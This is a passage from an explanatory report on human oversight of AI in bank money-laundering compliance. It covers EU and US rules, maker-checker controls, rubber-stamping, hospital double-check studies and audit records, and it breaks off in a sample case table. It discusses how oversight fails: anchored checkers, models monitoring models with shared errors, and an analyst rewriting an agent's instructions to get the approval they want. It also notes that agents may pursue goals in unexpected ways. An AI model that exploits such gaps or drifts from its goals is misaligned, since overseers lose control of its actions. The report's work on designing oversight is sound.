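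The last row could also cover automatic changes in monitoring, because Article 20 of the regulation lists ongoing monitoring as one of the due diligence measures. If software monitors the florist's account less closely because a score has fallen, the bank has arguably reduced its due diligence and needs a person to intervene. A narrower reading would cover only formal moves between simplified, standard and enhanced checks. The difference matters a lot to a bank whose software adjusts its thresholds for each customer.

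Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful", but its stated purpose of ensuring accurate decisions helps to interpret the word. An employee who must accept a model's refusal of a customer can't ensure that the refusal is accurate, so a binding output appears to be unlawful for the decisions on the list. A rule that lets staff reject applicants the model accepts, but doesn't let them accept those it rejects, probably fails the requirement too, because nobody can correct a wrongful refusal.

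The paragraph doesn't specify whether the person must act before the decision takes effect. A bank might let software refuse applicants immediately and have an employee review the refusals every Friday. By then, someone may have gone a week without an account to receive wages. Requiring an employee to approve each refusal first would be safer for both the bank and the applicant.

The rule is also based on the assumption that human intervention makes decisions more accurate, but in the experiments described earlier it often did not. If intervention has to ensure accuracy, the bank should measure how accurate its reviewers are.

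The customer's right to an explanation is hardest to honour when the bank has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). Suppose a bank reports a florist and then closes the account. The florist may ask why and challenge the closure, but the bank may not disclose the report. That ban covers only the report, so the bank must still give the florist some reason for the closure. "Your payments did not match the business you described" might be enough, though a launderer would probably guess that the bank had reported them.

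### Data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

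Article 76(5) will probably count as a legal authorisation of this kind. For the decisions on its list, it requires human intervention even if nobody complains, whereas the GDPR's contract exception lets a firm wait for a customer to ask for a human.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm cannot avoid the article by having an employee sign off on whatever the machine decides. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

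The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

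The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

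Suppose a bank closes nearly every account that a vendor's model scores above 0.95 for money-laundering risk. Under the court's reasoning, Article 22 would probably apply to the score even if an employee signed each closure. It probably wouldn't apply if the score only raised an alert that an analyst then investigated, because an alert by itself has little effect on the customer.

The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A bank's override rate would be natural evidence of reliance, and a very low rate could count against the bank even if its written policy gave staff full discretion. The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice on the Durham police tool is based on a similar idea, that heavy reliance can turn a recommendation into a decision.

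A later judgment, in February 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile-phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

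The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), comes closer to prohibiting subordination in general. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies by listing products and uses. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The organisation that uses the system must choose suitable overseers. In the Act's recitals, the European Union describes them as people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

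An arrangement that binds front-line staff might still comply, because Article 14 gives these powers to the overseers, not to everyone who works with the system. An organisation could require its staff to follow the output but let a supervisor reverse it. The supervisor would have to be able to intervene in a single case, so a committee that could only switch the system off the following month would not be enough.

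The law is less clear on whether an organisation could deny everyone an override. The list of powers applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If people have only seconds to act and their overrides do more harm than good, withholding the override serves that aim.

On the other hand, nearly every provider could claim that its machine decides better than people, so a loose reading would leave Article 14 with little effect. "Proportionate" is also more naturally read as limiting how burdensome a safeguard may be than as determining whether overseers have any power at all. A reasonable compromise would be to accept the argument only from a provider that has measured both rates in the override calculation, for that type of decision and with realistic users.

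Courts have not had to settle this, because the obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. According to the recitals, delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

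The 2026 regulation also makes two changes that could weaken oversight. The European Commission may limit the Article 14 requirements for some products if other EU product law gives equivalent protection, and must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Organisations must still support their staff in understanding AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

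The AI Act leaves human oversight requirements for aircraft, cars and trains to each sector's own legislation, so Article 14 will not govern whether pilots must follow resolution advisories. TCAS II probably also falls outside the Act's definition of AI, because people wrote its rules.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it considers the two checks disproportionate.

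Suppose two people check each match, and each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both confirm a false match 9% of the time, but at least one rejects a true match 9.75% of the time. Requiring both to confirm is therefore most useful when stopping the wrong person is worse than missing the right one. The checks have to be separate because a second person who sees the first person's answer will tend to repeat the first person's mistakes.

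The rule doesn't cover a bank that compares a new customer's selfie with their passport. The Act treats this as verification, since the system only confirms that the customer is who they claim to be.

### Whether money-laundering monitoring is high-risk

A bank's transaction monitoring is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, but does not include banks' money-laundering checks.

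The list includes some AI that police forces use, or that others use on their behalf. A bank's monitoring of its customers probably falls outside this category because the bank acts under its own legal duty, although looking for criminals could be described as police work. The Act's recitals exclude even financial intelligence units from the category when they carry out administrative analysis under money-laundering law. It would be odd to treat the bank that sends a report more strictly than the public body that analyses it.

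The same software can become high-risk if the bank uses it for something else. If a bank used its money-laundering score to decide who could have an overdraft, it would be assessing creditworthiness and Article 14 would apply. The Commission can also add to the list of high-risk uses. For ordinary monitoring, though, Article 76(5) and the GDPR will matter more.

### The bunq ruling

A supervisor may also object to how a bank uses software even if no law requires a human decision. The Dutch online bank bunq, for example, relied heavily on data about its customers and monitored their transactions for behaviour that didn't fit, instead of questioning every new customer at length. Dutch law required banks to establish the purpose and intended nature of each customer relationship. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, considered bunq's approach inadequate and ordered the bank to change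 it.

In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, largely sided with bunq. The law required banks to achieve a result but let them choose the method, so the central bank had to show that bunq's screening failed to achieve that result. It had not done so. The tribunal agreed with the central bank on some other points, including bunq's checks on the source of politically exposed customers' money.

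The ruling gave bunq the right to use data-driven screening to meet an open legal standard. It did not decide whether the output may bind staff, or whether a person must approve decisions about customers. Bunq was still responsible for the results of the method it chose. In 2025 the central bank fined it €2.6 million for failing to properly investigate some signs of possible money laundering.

The new EU regulation will give banks somewhat less freedom to choose their methods. It lists the information they must obtain where necessary, including the source of funds and the expected level of activity. A bank can still argue under the words "where necessary", as bunq did, that its data make some questions pointless.

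### The position in the United States

US law has no equivalent of Article 76(5). Banks must have internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a designated compliance officer, but no federal rule requires a person to close each alert. In a 2018 joint statement, regulators encouraged banks to try AI for money-laundering compliance and said that a failed pilot would not in itself lead to criticism. In October 2025 they clarified that banks need not document a decision not to file a SAR, so examiners may have little to review when a system closes an alert automatically.

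Supervisors have had more influence through guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. Their 2011 guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. This challenge applies to the model as a whole, so analysts who must follow its outputs could still support it by reporting errors. OCC Bulletin 2026-13 has replaced the 2011 guidance for national banks.

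The new bulletin covers models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as a classifier that scores transactions. For the rest, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has published a separate framework for its examiners. It uses the US administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence". (The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.)

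The framework suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, an agent that permanently closes alerts needs tighter control than an identical agent that only gathers facts.

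The OCC's approach fits well with setting a control level for each decision, but it gives banks less certainty than the EU rule. The OCC writes that controls "could" increase with the consequences and leaves the judgement to examiners. An American bank can therefore automate more without breaking a specific rule, but it may not know until an examination whether its supervisor accepts the arrangement.

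### Ability, authority and incentive

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation report called *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its twelve recommendations are not binding, and the FSB describes them as a menu. Sound Practice 10 covers human oversight, which the FSB considers meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

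An arrangement can fail one part of this test while meeting the others. A skilled analyst who must follow the machine's output has no authority, so the bank can't count them as an overseer. A new employee may have authority but not know enough to recognise an error. An experienced analyst with full authority has little incentive to look closely if the bank judges staff by how many alerts they close. For this reason, the FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

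The report lists six common forms of oversight. Three are human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The FSB's human-in-the-loop is stricter than the EU expert group's version, because a person must approve every decision, which may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed. The other three forms are:

- **AI-in-the-loop:** AI helps people with monitoring, for example by raising automated alerts that they respond to.
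- **Kill switch:** people can halt the system, restrict it or return the work to human staff in stages.
- **Contestability:** people affected by an output can appeal and obtain redress.

A bank could require an analyst to follow the AI's output and still have human-in-command, a kill switch and contestability. Management could set the limits, a duty manager could halt the system, and a customer could appeal to somebody else. But contestability does little for alerts that the software closes, since no customer will complain about not being investigated.

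Like the EDPS, the FSB treats constant overrides as a warning sign about the system. It also wants firms to investigate whether people who approve every recommendation unchanged are rubber-stamping. Staff who monitor a system after deployment should not have helped to design or develop it. When agents make financial transactions above a certain value, the report suggests human approval or dual authorisation.

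The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the guidance calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

The final version drops a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB explains that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is a useful correction. A manager might reasonably give a junior analyst more freedom after a year of good work, because a person who handles ordinary cases sensibly will probably recognise a very strange one. An agent's good record on ordinary cases is weaker evidence that it will recognise a strange one. A trigger tied to the case, such as any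 alert involving a new type of company, doesn't depend on the agent's record.

### Responsibility for the whole process

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a May 2026 article on Risk.net, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB doubt that checking individual outputs is an adequate safeguard for generative AI. These executives want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before using AI.

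The amount of work is one reason to agree with them. Suppose an AI system writes up 2,000 alerts a day, and each takes ten minutes to check properly. That is 333 hours of work a day, enough for about 44 people working seven and a half hours each. If the bank employs ten reviewers, each alert gets a little over two minutes. The reviewers can't fix this by trying harder, but someone responsible for the whole process can hire more staff, reduce the number of alerts or stop using the system.

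Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, banks must make a named senior manager responsible for their defences against financial crime. Regulators can penalise a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and AI testing programmes.

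This also puts the blame closer to the people with control. A reviewer with two minutes per alert is a likely moral crumple zone, whereas a senior manager can usually change the arrangement. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* takes a similar view of EU law, arguing that the human role as a whole needs effective governance if automated systems are to serve individuals and society.

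Responsibility for the process is less useful to a customer harmed by one bad decision. A manager responsible for half a million decisions a year may truthfully tell the florist that the error rate is low, but the florist needs someone to look at the 23 payments and reverse the closure if it was wrong. Article 76(5) will at least require a person to consider that decision, however well the overall process works.

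The two approaches therefore suit different decisions. Individual intervention makes most sense when a bank excludes a customer, because these decisions are relatively few and each can do serious harm. Responsibility for the process matters more when software suppresses or closes alerts, because there are too many cases for people to check and Article 76(5) doesn't require anyone to review them. A senior manager can answer for those cases only if the bank regularly checks a sample of them for launderers.

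## Maker-checker: one party decides, another approves

Senior managers who are responsible for thousands of decisions can't read them all, so they need a control that doesn't rely on a single person or model being right. Maker-checker, the control that stops a clerk from releasing a payment they entered, can apply to a single decision, such as closing the florist's alert. It can also apply to a setting that governs thousands of decisions, such as the score below which no analyst sees an alert.

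### The parts of the control

Suppose a model proposes closing the florist's alert and an analyst has to approve the closure. The two need separate identities in the bank's systems. If the model works through the analyst's login, the log will show one person preparing and approving the same closure. Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, describe a platform that gives each AI agent its own entry in the same corporate directory as the staff, and allows no shared or anonymous agents. (They work for Zafin, which makes the platform, and the agents in their study write banking software.)

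The maker and checker also need different permissions. The maker can prepare a closure but not carry it out, and the checker can release it or send it back but not edit it. A checker who changes a payment from £48,000 to £84,000 and then releases it has made a new decision that nobody else has checked. The correction should go back to the maker or on to a third person.

Software has to block self-approval case by case, because an employee covering for a colleague may hold both roles. AI makes self-approval harder to spot. An analyst might rewrite an agent's instructions until it recommends closing an alert, then approve the recommendation. The log would show two identities even though only the analyst had exercised any judgement.

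Approvals need a reason as much as rejections do, because approving becomes the easier choice if only rejections need an explanation. Devin (2026) argues in *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation On Sound Practices* that a bare approval record shouldn't count as evidence that anyone tested the output. The checker should give a reason that someone else can verify, such as "the invoices match all 23 payments" rather than "reviewed, no concerns".

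If the maker and checker still disagree after a rejection, the case should go to a third person with the authority to settle it. The maker shouldn't be able to resubmit it to a more lenient checker. The bank also has to decide what happens when nobody responds. Under maker-checker, nothing takes effect until someone approves it. If the software releases a case after 30 minutes without a response, the control level is "acts unless vetoed".

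### Origins in bank losses

In 1995 the British bank Barings collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses of more than £800 million. He could hide them because he also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades.

A draft framework for internal control from the Bank for International Settlements reported that supervisors who review major bank losses typically find poor segregation of duties among the main causes. It warned against letting one person control both trading and its back office, or both approve and make a payment. The final version, from September 1998, was the first internationally accepted framework for supervisors to evaluate banks' internal controls, according to *Basel Committee*, a page in the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook.

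The current Basel Core Principles, which BIS also publishes, use the term "four-eyes principle" for several controls: segregation of duties, cross-checking, double signatures and dual control of assets, such as requiring two people to open a vault. National regulators can make the principle binding. For example, the Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* requires banks to include it in their internal controls.

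Maker-checker deters theft partly because two employees who collude both risk losing their jobs and possibly going to prison. An AI model faces neither risk, so when a model is the maker, the bank has to separate the checker from whoever controls the model's instructions and data.

### Independent and anchored checkers

How much a checker helps depends mostly on whether they reach their own view. Suppose the maker is wrong in 4% of cases and the checker misses 20% of those errors. The share of cases in which an error escapes is:

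0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose the checker sees the maker's answer first, is anchored on it, and misses 70% of the errors:

0.04 × 0.70 = 0.028, or 2.8%

In 10,000 cases, the independent checker misses 80 errors and the anchored checker misses 280. The records would look much the same, with two names on every case.

Adding more anchored checkers is a poor substitute for an independent one. Even if each missed only 70% of the errors left by the previous ones, it would take five of them to do better than one independent checker. They would probably miss many of the same errors, so more than five would be needed.

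In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025). A payments employee and a second employee assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the transaction was posted. Citigroup did not confirm the amount and said that other controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank. The third employee had different evidence from the first two, and giving a checker different evidence can matter as much as hiding earlier answers from them.

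Wrong rejections usually do less harm under maker-checker than under a full override. A rejected case goes back to the maker, so a wrong rejection normally causes a delay rather than a wrong decision. The delay can still be serious if the case is an urgent payment.

### Who makes and who checks

When AI is the maker and a person is the checker, the person is most useful if they have information the model doesn't. For example, a checker might remember that the florist phoned last week about a large wedding order. They may also notice that the model's conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. But they will struggle to notice what the model left out. In the test on stolen cryptocurrency, the agent's list of transfers from the Bybit theft was 94% correct but omitted about 99% of the relevant ones.

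Showing the checker the original transactions before the model's recommendation would help, but it uses up much of the time the bank hoped to save. It therefore suits decisions to close an account better than routine alerts.

Reversing the roles works well for slips, because software can compare every payment with its invoice and doesn't get tired. The software can be as simple as a fixed limit on the size of a credit, which could have stopped the $81 trillion entry. A learned model can check things that are harder to write as a rule, such as whether an analyst's closing note explains why the florist's money went abroad. But it will miss facts that never reached the bank's records, and may miss habitual mistakes it learned from analysts' past decisions.

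An AI checker can also raise too many objections. Suppose analysts make 400 errors in 10,000 cases, and the model catches 80% of the errors but wrongly objects to 5% of the correct decisions. It raises 320 justified objections and 480 unjustified ones. Analysts who find that most objections are wrong may start dismissing them all. If analysts aren't allowed to dismiss objections, they have to defer to the model, so another person should settle the disagreements.

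When there are tens of thousands of cases, having one model check another may be the only affordable way to check them all. The second model can catch a misread date or a claim that the records don't support. However, two models that learned from similar data or read the same incomplete file may make the same mistakes. Devin raises this concern about AI monitoring AI and wants firms to test such oversight, though he offers no measurements.

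In Sharma's fraud test, a check that relied on the agent and the classifier disagreeing would have missed 71% of the agent's errors, about as bad as the anchored checker above. This is only a rough guide to how large the problem can be, because the agent had seen the classifier's score and the test used only uncertain cases. Two models working separately on ordinary cases might do better. Giving the second model the original records, without the first model's answer or summary, should help.

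People then need to sample the cases on which the models agree, because staff who review only the disagreements will miss any error that both models make.

### Approving the arrangement itself

A pilot has about five seconds to respond to a resolution advisory, so nobody has time to countersign it. But people can check the software and the rule that binds the pilot before the flight. Similarly, when a bank's model closes alerts faster than anyone can read them, people can check the model and the rules for its use in advance. The most important human decision is then whether to let the model close alerts.

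Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after nobody caught an error in installing its trading software, which used fixed logic rather than learned AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once activated it. On 1 August, the old function began sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

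Nobody could have approved those trades one at a time, but a second technician could have compared the eight servers before trading began. Knight had no written procedure requiring this. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. The SEC notes that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and did not act on them.

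A bank can apply maker-checker to each change that affects many later decisions. The imaginary bank might do it like this, with a named person in each role:

| Change | Who proposes it | Who approves it | What the approver examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control level: let the model close some alerts itself | Alert team leader | Compliance officer | Error rates of the model and of analysts on that type of alert |
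| Threshold: raise the alert score from 0.90 to 0.95 | Head of transaction monitoring | Compliance officer | A sample of customers who score between the two |
| Model release: install a retrained model | Lead developer | Independent validator | Results on cases with known answers, and the version on every server |
| Exception: stop alerts on a payroll company for 60 days | Analyst | Reporting officer | The reason, the accounts it covers and the end date |

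The approver should be someone who gains nothing from a shorter queue, unlike a team leader whose targets depend on the backlog.

Exceptions need an end date because people forget them. Each may look harmless when someone approves it, but after a few years the forgotten ones can leave a large group of customers unmonitored. Knight's old function sat unused on its servers for nine years before it caused trouble.

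A vendor may update its model without anyone at the bank proposing the change. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, recommend contracts that require the vendor to tell the bank about such updates. The bank can then treat the update as a new release and test it before relying on it.

Stopping a model should need only one person, like any other move to a lower control level. Duffus and May, of the compliance company Wolters Kluwer, want each high-risk model to have a named owner with authority to switch it off, because committees tend to stall when speed matters. They also want a tested way to work without the model, since managers may otherwise be unwilling to switch it off. In their company's survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% named either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared.

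Approving the arrangement takes far less time than checking each decision. Suppose the higher threshold would remove 6,000 alerts a year, and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take 3,000 hours a year. Reviewing a random 300 before approving the change would take 150 hours and could prevent a mistake that would otherwise affect every later case.

### Sampling the alerts that a model closed

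Approval at the start doesn't show that a model is still working a year later. Whitmore (2026), a former financial-crime director at NatWest, writes that regulated firms should support human decisions with extensive quality reviews. He also notes that some firms use machine learning to close "obvious" false positives. Those closures need quality reviews too.

Suppose a model closes 50,000 alerts in a year, and reviewers read a random 300 without finding a mistake. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier for safety tests, the bank can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the closures are wrong, which still allows some 500 mistakes among the 50,000. (If 1% were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) A larger sample gives a tighter limit:

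| Closures reviewed, with no mistakes found | Highest plausible error rate | Possible mistakes in 50,000 | Work at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 150 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 500 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 1,500 hours |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every wrong closure they read. If they see the model's reasons first and miss 70% of the mistakes, they could find no errors in a sample of 300 and the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.3%, or nearly 1,700 wrongly closed alerts.

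A random sample also gives little information about small groups. If 500 of the closures concern newly formed companies, a sample of 300 will contain about three of those closures. The bank should draw extra cases from such groups and report those results separately, because they don't represent all closures.

Another check is to rerun the model on a fixed set of old cases at regular intervals. Daya and colleagues argue that this scheduled replay makes oversight defensible once people can no longer review every item. Replay can reveal changes in the model's behaviour. Because the old cases stay the same, the bank also needs fresh samples to detect changes in how launderers behave.

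Devin accepts that firms can't keep a detailed justification for every low-stakes output. He says they can keep evidence about the system as a whole, including the approved thresholds, how they handle exceptions, and samples that someone can reconstruct. He adds that firms should sample more deeply as the volume of decisions grows, so that they can't use scale as an excuse for having no evidence.

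### Signs and tests of rubber-stamping

A checker who agrees with the maker 96 times out of 100 soon learns that approving is nearly always right. As the queue grows, the checker reads less of each file. The maker may also take less care because someone else will look at the case. The control can then become a formality without either of them intending it.

Approval rates are as easy to misread as override rates. If the maker is wrong in 4% of cases, a checker who catches 80% of the errors and never rejects a correct decision approves 96.8% of cases. A checker who catches only 30% of the errors approves 98.8%. The first checker would also approve 98.8% if the maker were wrong in only 1.5% of cases.

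The time a checker spends on each case is easy to record and can expose the worst checking. If a file takes eight minutes to read and a checker approves it in 20 seconds, they can't have read it. A burst of approvals just before the end of a shift is also suspicious. But a long time doesn't prove that the checker read the file, since it may have been open on the screen while they were away.

A bank can directly measure how often a checker misses errors by planting test cases. It puts cases with known errors into the ordinary queue and makes sure that none can take effect. Out of 20 such cases, a checker who misses 20% of errors will catch about 16, while one who misses 70% will catch about six. Staff should know that the bank does this but not which cases it has planted.

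Hospitals use a similar method in training. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff looked for planted hazards, such as an expired drug or a patient's documented allergy. They detected or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check. A test that counted only the hazards would have made the double-check seem more thorough than it was.

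In a blind second review, someone judges a case without seeing the maker's or the checker's answer. Suppose a checker handles 1,000 cases and rejects 12, all correctly. Blind reviewers then examine the 988 approved cases and find 28 more errors. The checker caught 12 of 40 errors and missed 70%. A bank would normally review only a sample and scale up the result, which makes the estimate less certain. Blind reviewers make mistakes too, so an experienced investigator should look at the disagreements before anyone blames the checker.

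If these tests show that a checker is rubber-stamping, the cause may be too heavy a workload.

### Evidence from hospitals

Much of the measured evidence on double-checking comes from medicine, where a second nurse often has to confirm a drug and its dose. Failures at banks tend to become public as single incidents, such as Citigroup's, which don't show how often the control works.

In 2016 observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect, for 3,563 of them. The nurses completed a double-check for more than 90% of these doses, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In the rest, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result.

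These checks made no measurable difference. The observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without a complete one. Many of the errors were minor, because the count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, so rushing alone doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

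When double-checking was optional, nurses chose it for about a quarter of doses. Checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for unchecked doses, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure. A check may be more useful when someone wants a colleague's opinion than when they need a signature, though the study can't show that checking caused the lower error rate.

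Other results are more favourable to double-checking. In a simulation with planted errors, seven of 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check found the errors, compared with two of 22 pairs who had to single-check. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed them. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses.

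*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, but only one fewer for about every 1,160 medications. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as in Sydney, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of nursing time.

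Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that an earlier review found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Of the three good-quality studies in that review, one found a significant benefit, one found none, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. Studies often count a check as done if the records show a second signature, so they can't distinguish independent checks from hasty confirmations.

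### The case against a second checker

Critics can use this evidence to argue that a second checker adds cost and weakens responsibility. Zhao and colleagues describe how each nurse may rely on the other, and how junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. An analyst may be just as reluctant to reject a case that a manager prepared.

Shared responsibility can even make the result worse than having no checker. Suppose a maker working alone is wrong in 4% of cases. Once someone else checks the work, the maker relaxes and is wrong in 6%. If the checker trusts the maker and misses 70% of the errors, the share that escapes is:

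0.06 × 0.70 = 0.042, or 4.2%

The organisation now pays two people and lets through more errors than before. With an independent checker who misses only 20% of errors, the share would be 1.2%, even if the maker relaxed just as much.

This is a strong objection to requiring a second signature on every case, but a weaker one to independent checks. The Sydney study included too few independent checks to show whether they work. Studies of medication errors also don't measure how much a second person deters theft, and deterring theft was one of the original reasons banks adopted this control.

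An organisation can reduce the shared responsibility by giving the maker and the checker different questions to answer. The maker might be responsible for finding all the florist's transactions, and the checker for judging whether the florist's explanation is plausible. If the explanation is absurd, the checker can't assume it was the maker's job to notice.

Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving double-checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them properly. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, appears to conflict with this advice. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, and they should have done worst if the checks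 explained the result. The units also reported their own errors, and some may have added checks because they already had a problem.

Having a second person review every routine alert is probably a poor use of a bank's time. Those hours would do more good if spent on independent reviews of account closures, blind checks of a sample of the alerts that software closed, and careful approval of each new threshold or model.

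## The record an auditor needs

An auditor may examine an alert a year after the bank dealt with it. By then the analyst may have left, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the customer's file may have changed. Two names on the case show only that two people clicked a button, so the auditor also needs to know what each of them saw and what the bank's rules let them do.

The Jersey Financial Services Commission, the island's financial regulator, distinguishes auditability from explainability in its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026). Auditability is the ability to show afterwards how an outcome came about, including the inputs, the system version, the output and any human override. Explainability is the ability to say why the system reached its result. A bank can therefore keep an auditable record of a model's decisions even if nobody fully understands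 the model.

### From questions to fields

An auditor's questions determine what the bank has to write down:

| Auditor's question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Why did this case reach a person? | The rule, score or referral that triggered the review |
| What did the machine output? | The exact output, with any score and written reasons, and the time |
| On what data and which version? | The data as they stood at that moment, and the versions of the model, its instructions, the rules and the thresholds |
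| What was the person allowed to do? | The control level and the permitted override in force at the time |
| What did the person do, and why? | Their identity, action and reason, the time, and whether they had already seen the machine's output |
| Who approved it? | The checker's identity, decision and reason, and what the checker examined |
| Who approved the arrangement? | The proposer, approver and owner, the justification and evidence, and the review date |

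The answer to the last question is the same for thousands of cases, so the bank can write it once in a standing record and cite that record's number and version in each case.

The record has to show the information the analyst had at the time, which is easy to get wrong. If the florist tells the bank in May that she has started exporting flowers, an auditor who opens her file in June will see an innocent explanation that the analyst didn't have in April. The bank therefore has to save a copy or a dated version of the customer file, not just a link to the live one.

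Ordinary computer logs record what the machine did better than what the person did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that current logging focuses on inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, although many serious failures come from confusion about roles and oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and machine, when someone exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision. Another proposed field compares the system's declared role with its observed one. This would have been useful to the police in Durham, where officers frequently followed a risk tool that was officially advisory.

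### One alert, two records

For example, the imaginary bank's model recommends closing the florist's alert. The analyst disagrees and escalates it, as the one-way override allows, and a second person approves the escalation.

| Field | Case record |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed rule 17, version 3: receipts above five times the monthly average, mostly sent on within 48 hours |
| Data | Saved copy of 12 months of payments and the customer's file, 1 April 2026, 02:10 |
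| Model | Language model, version 4.2, with instructions version 9 |
| Model's output | 1 April, 02:11: "Close. Higher income is consistent with Mother's Day trade." |
| Authority | Standing record 3, version 2: analyst may escalate |
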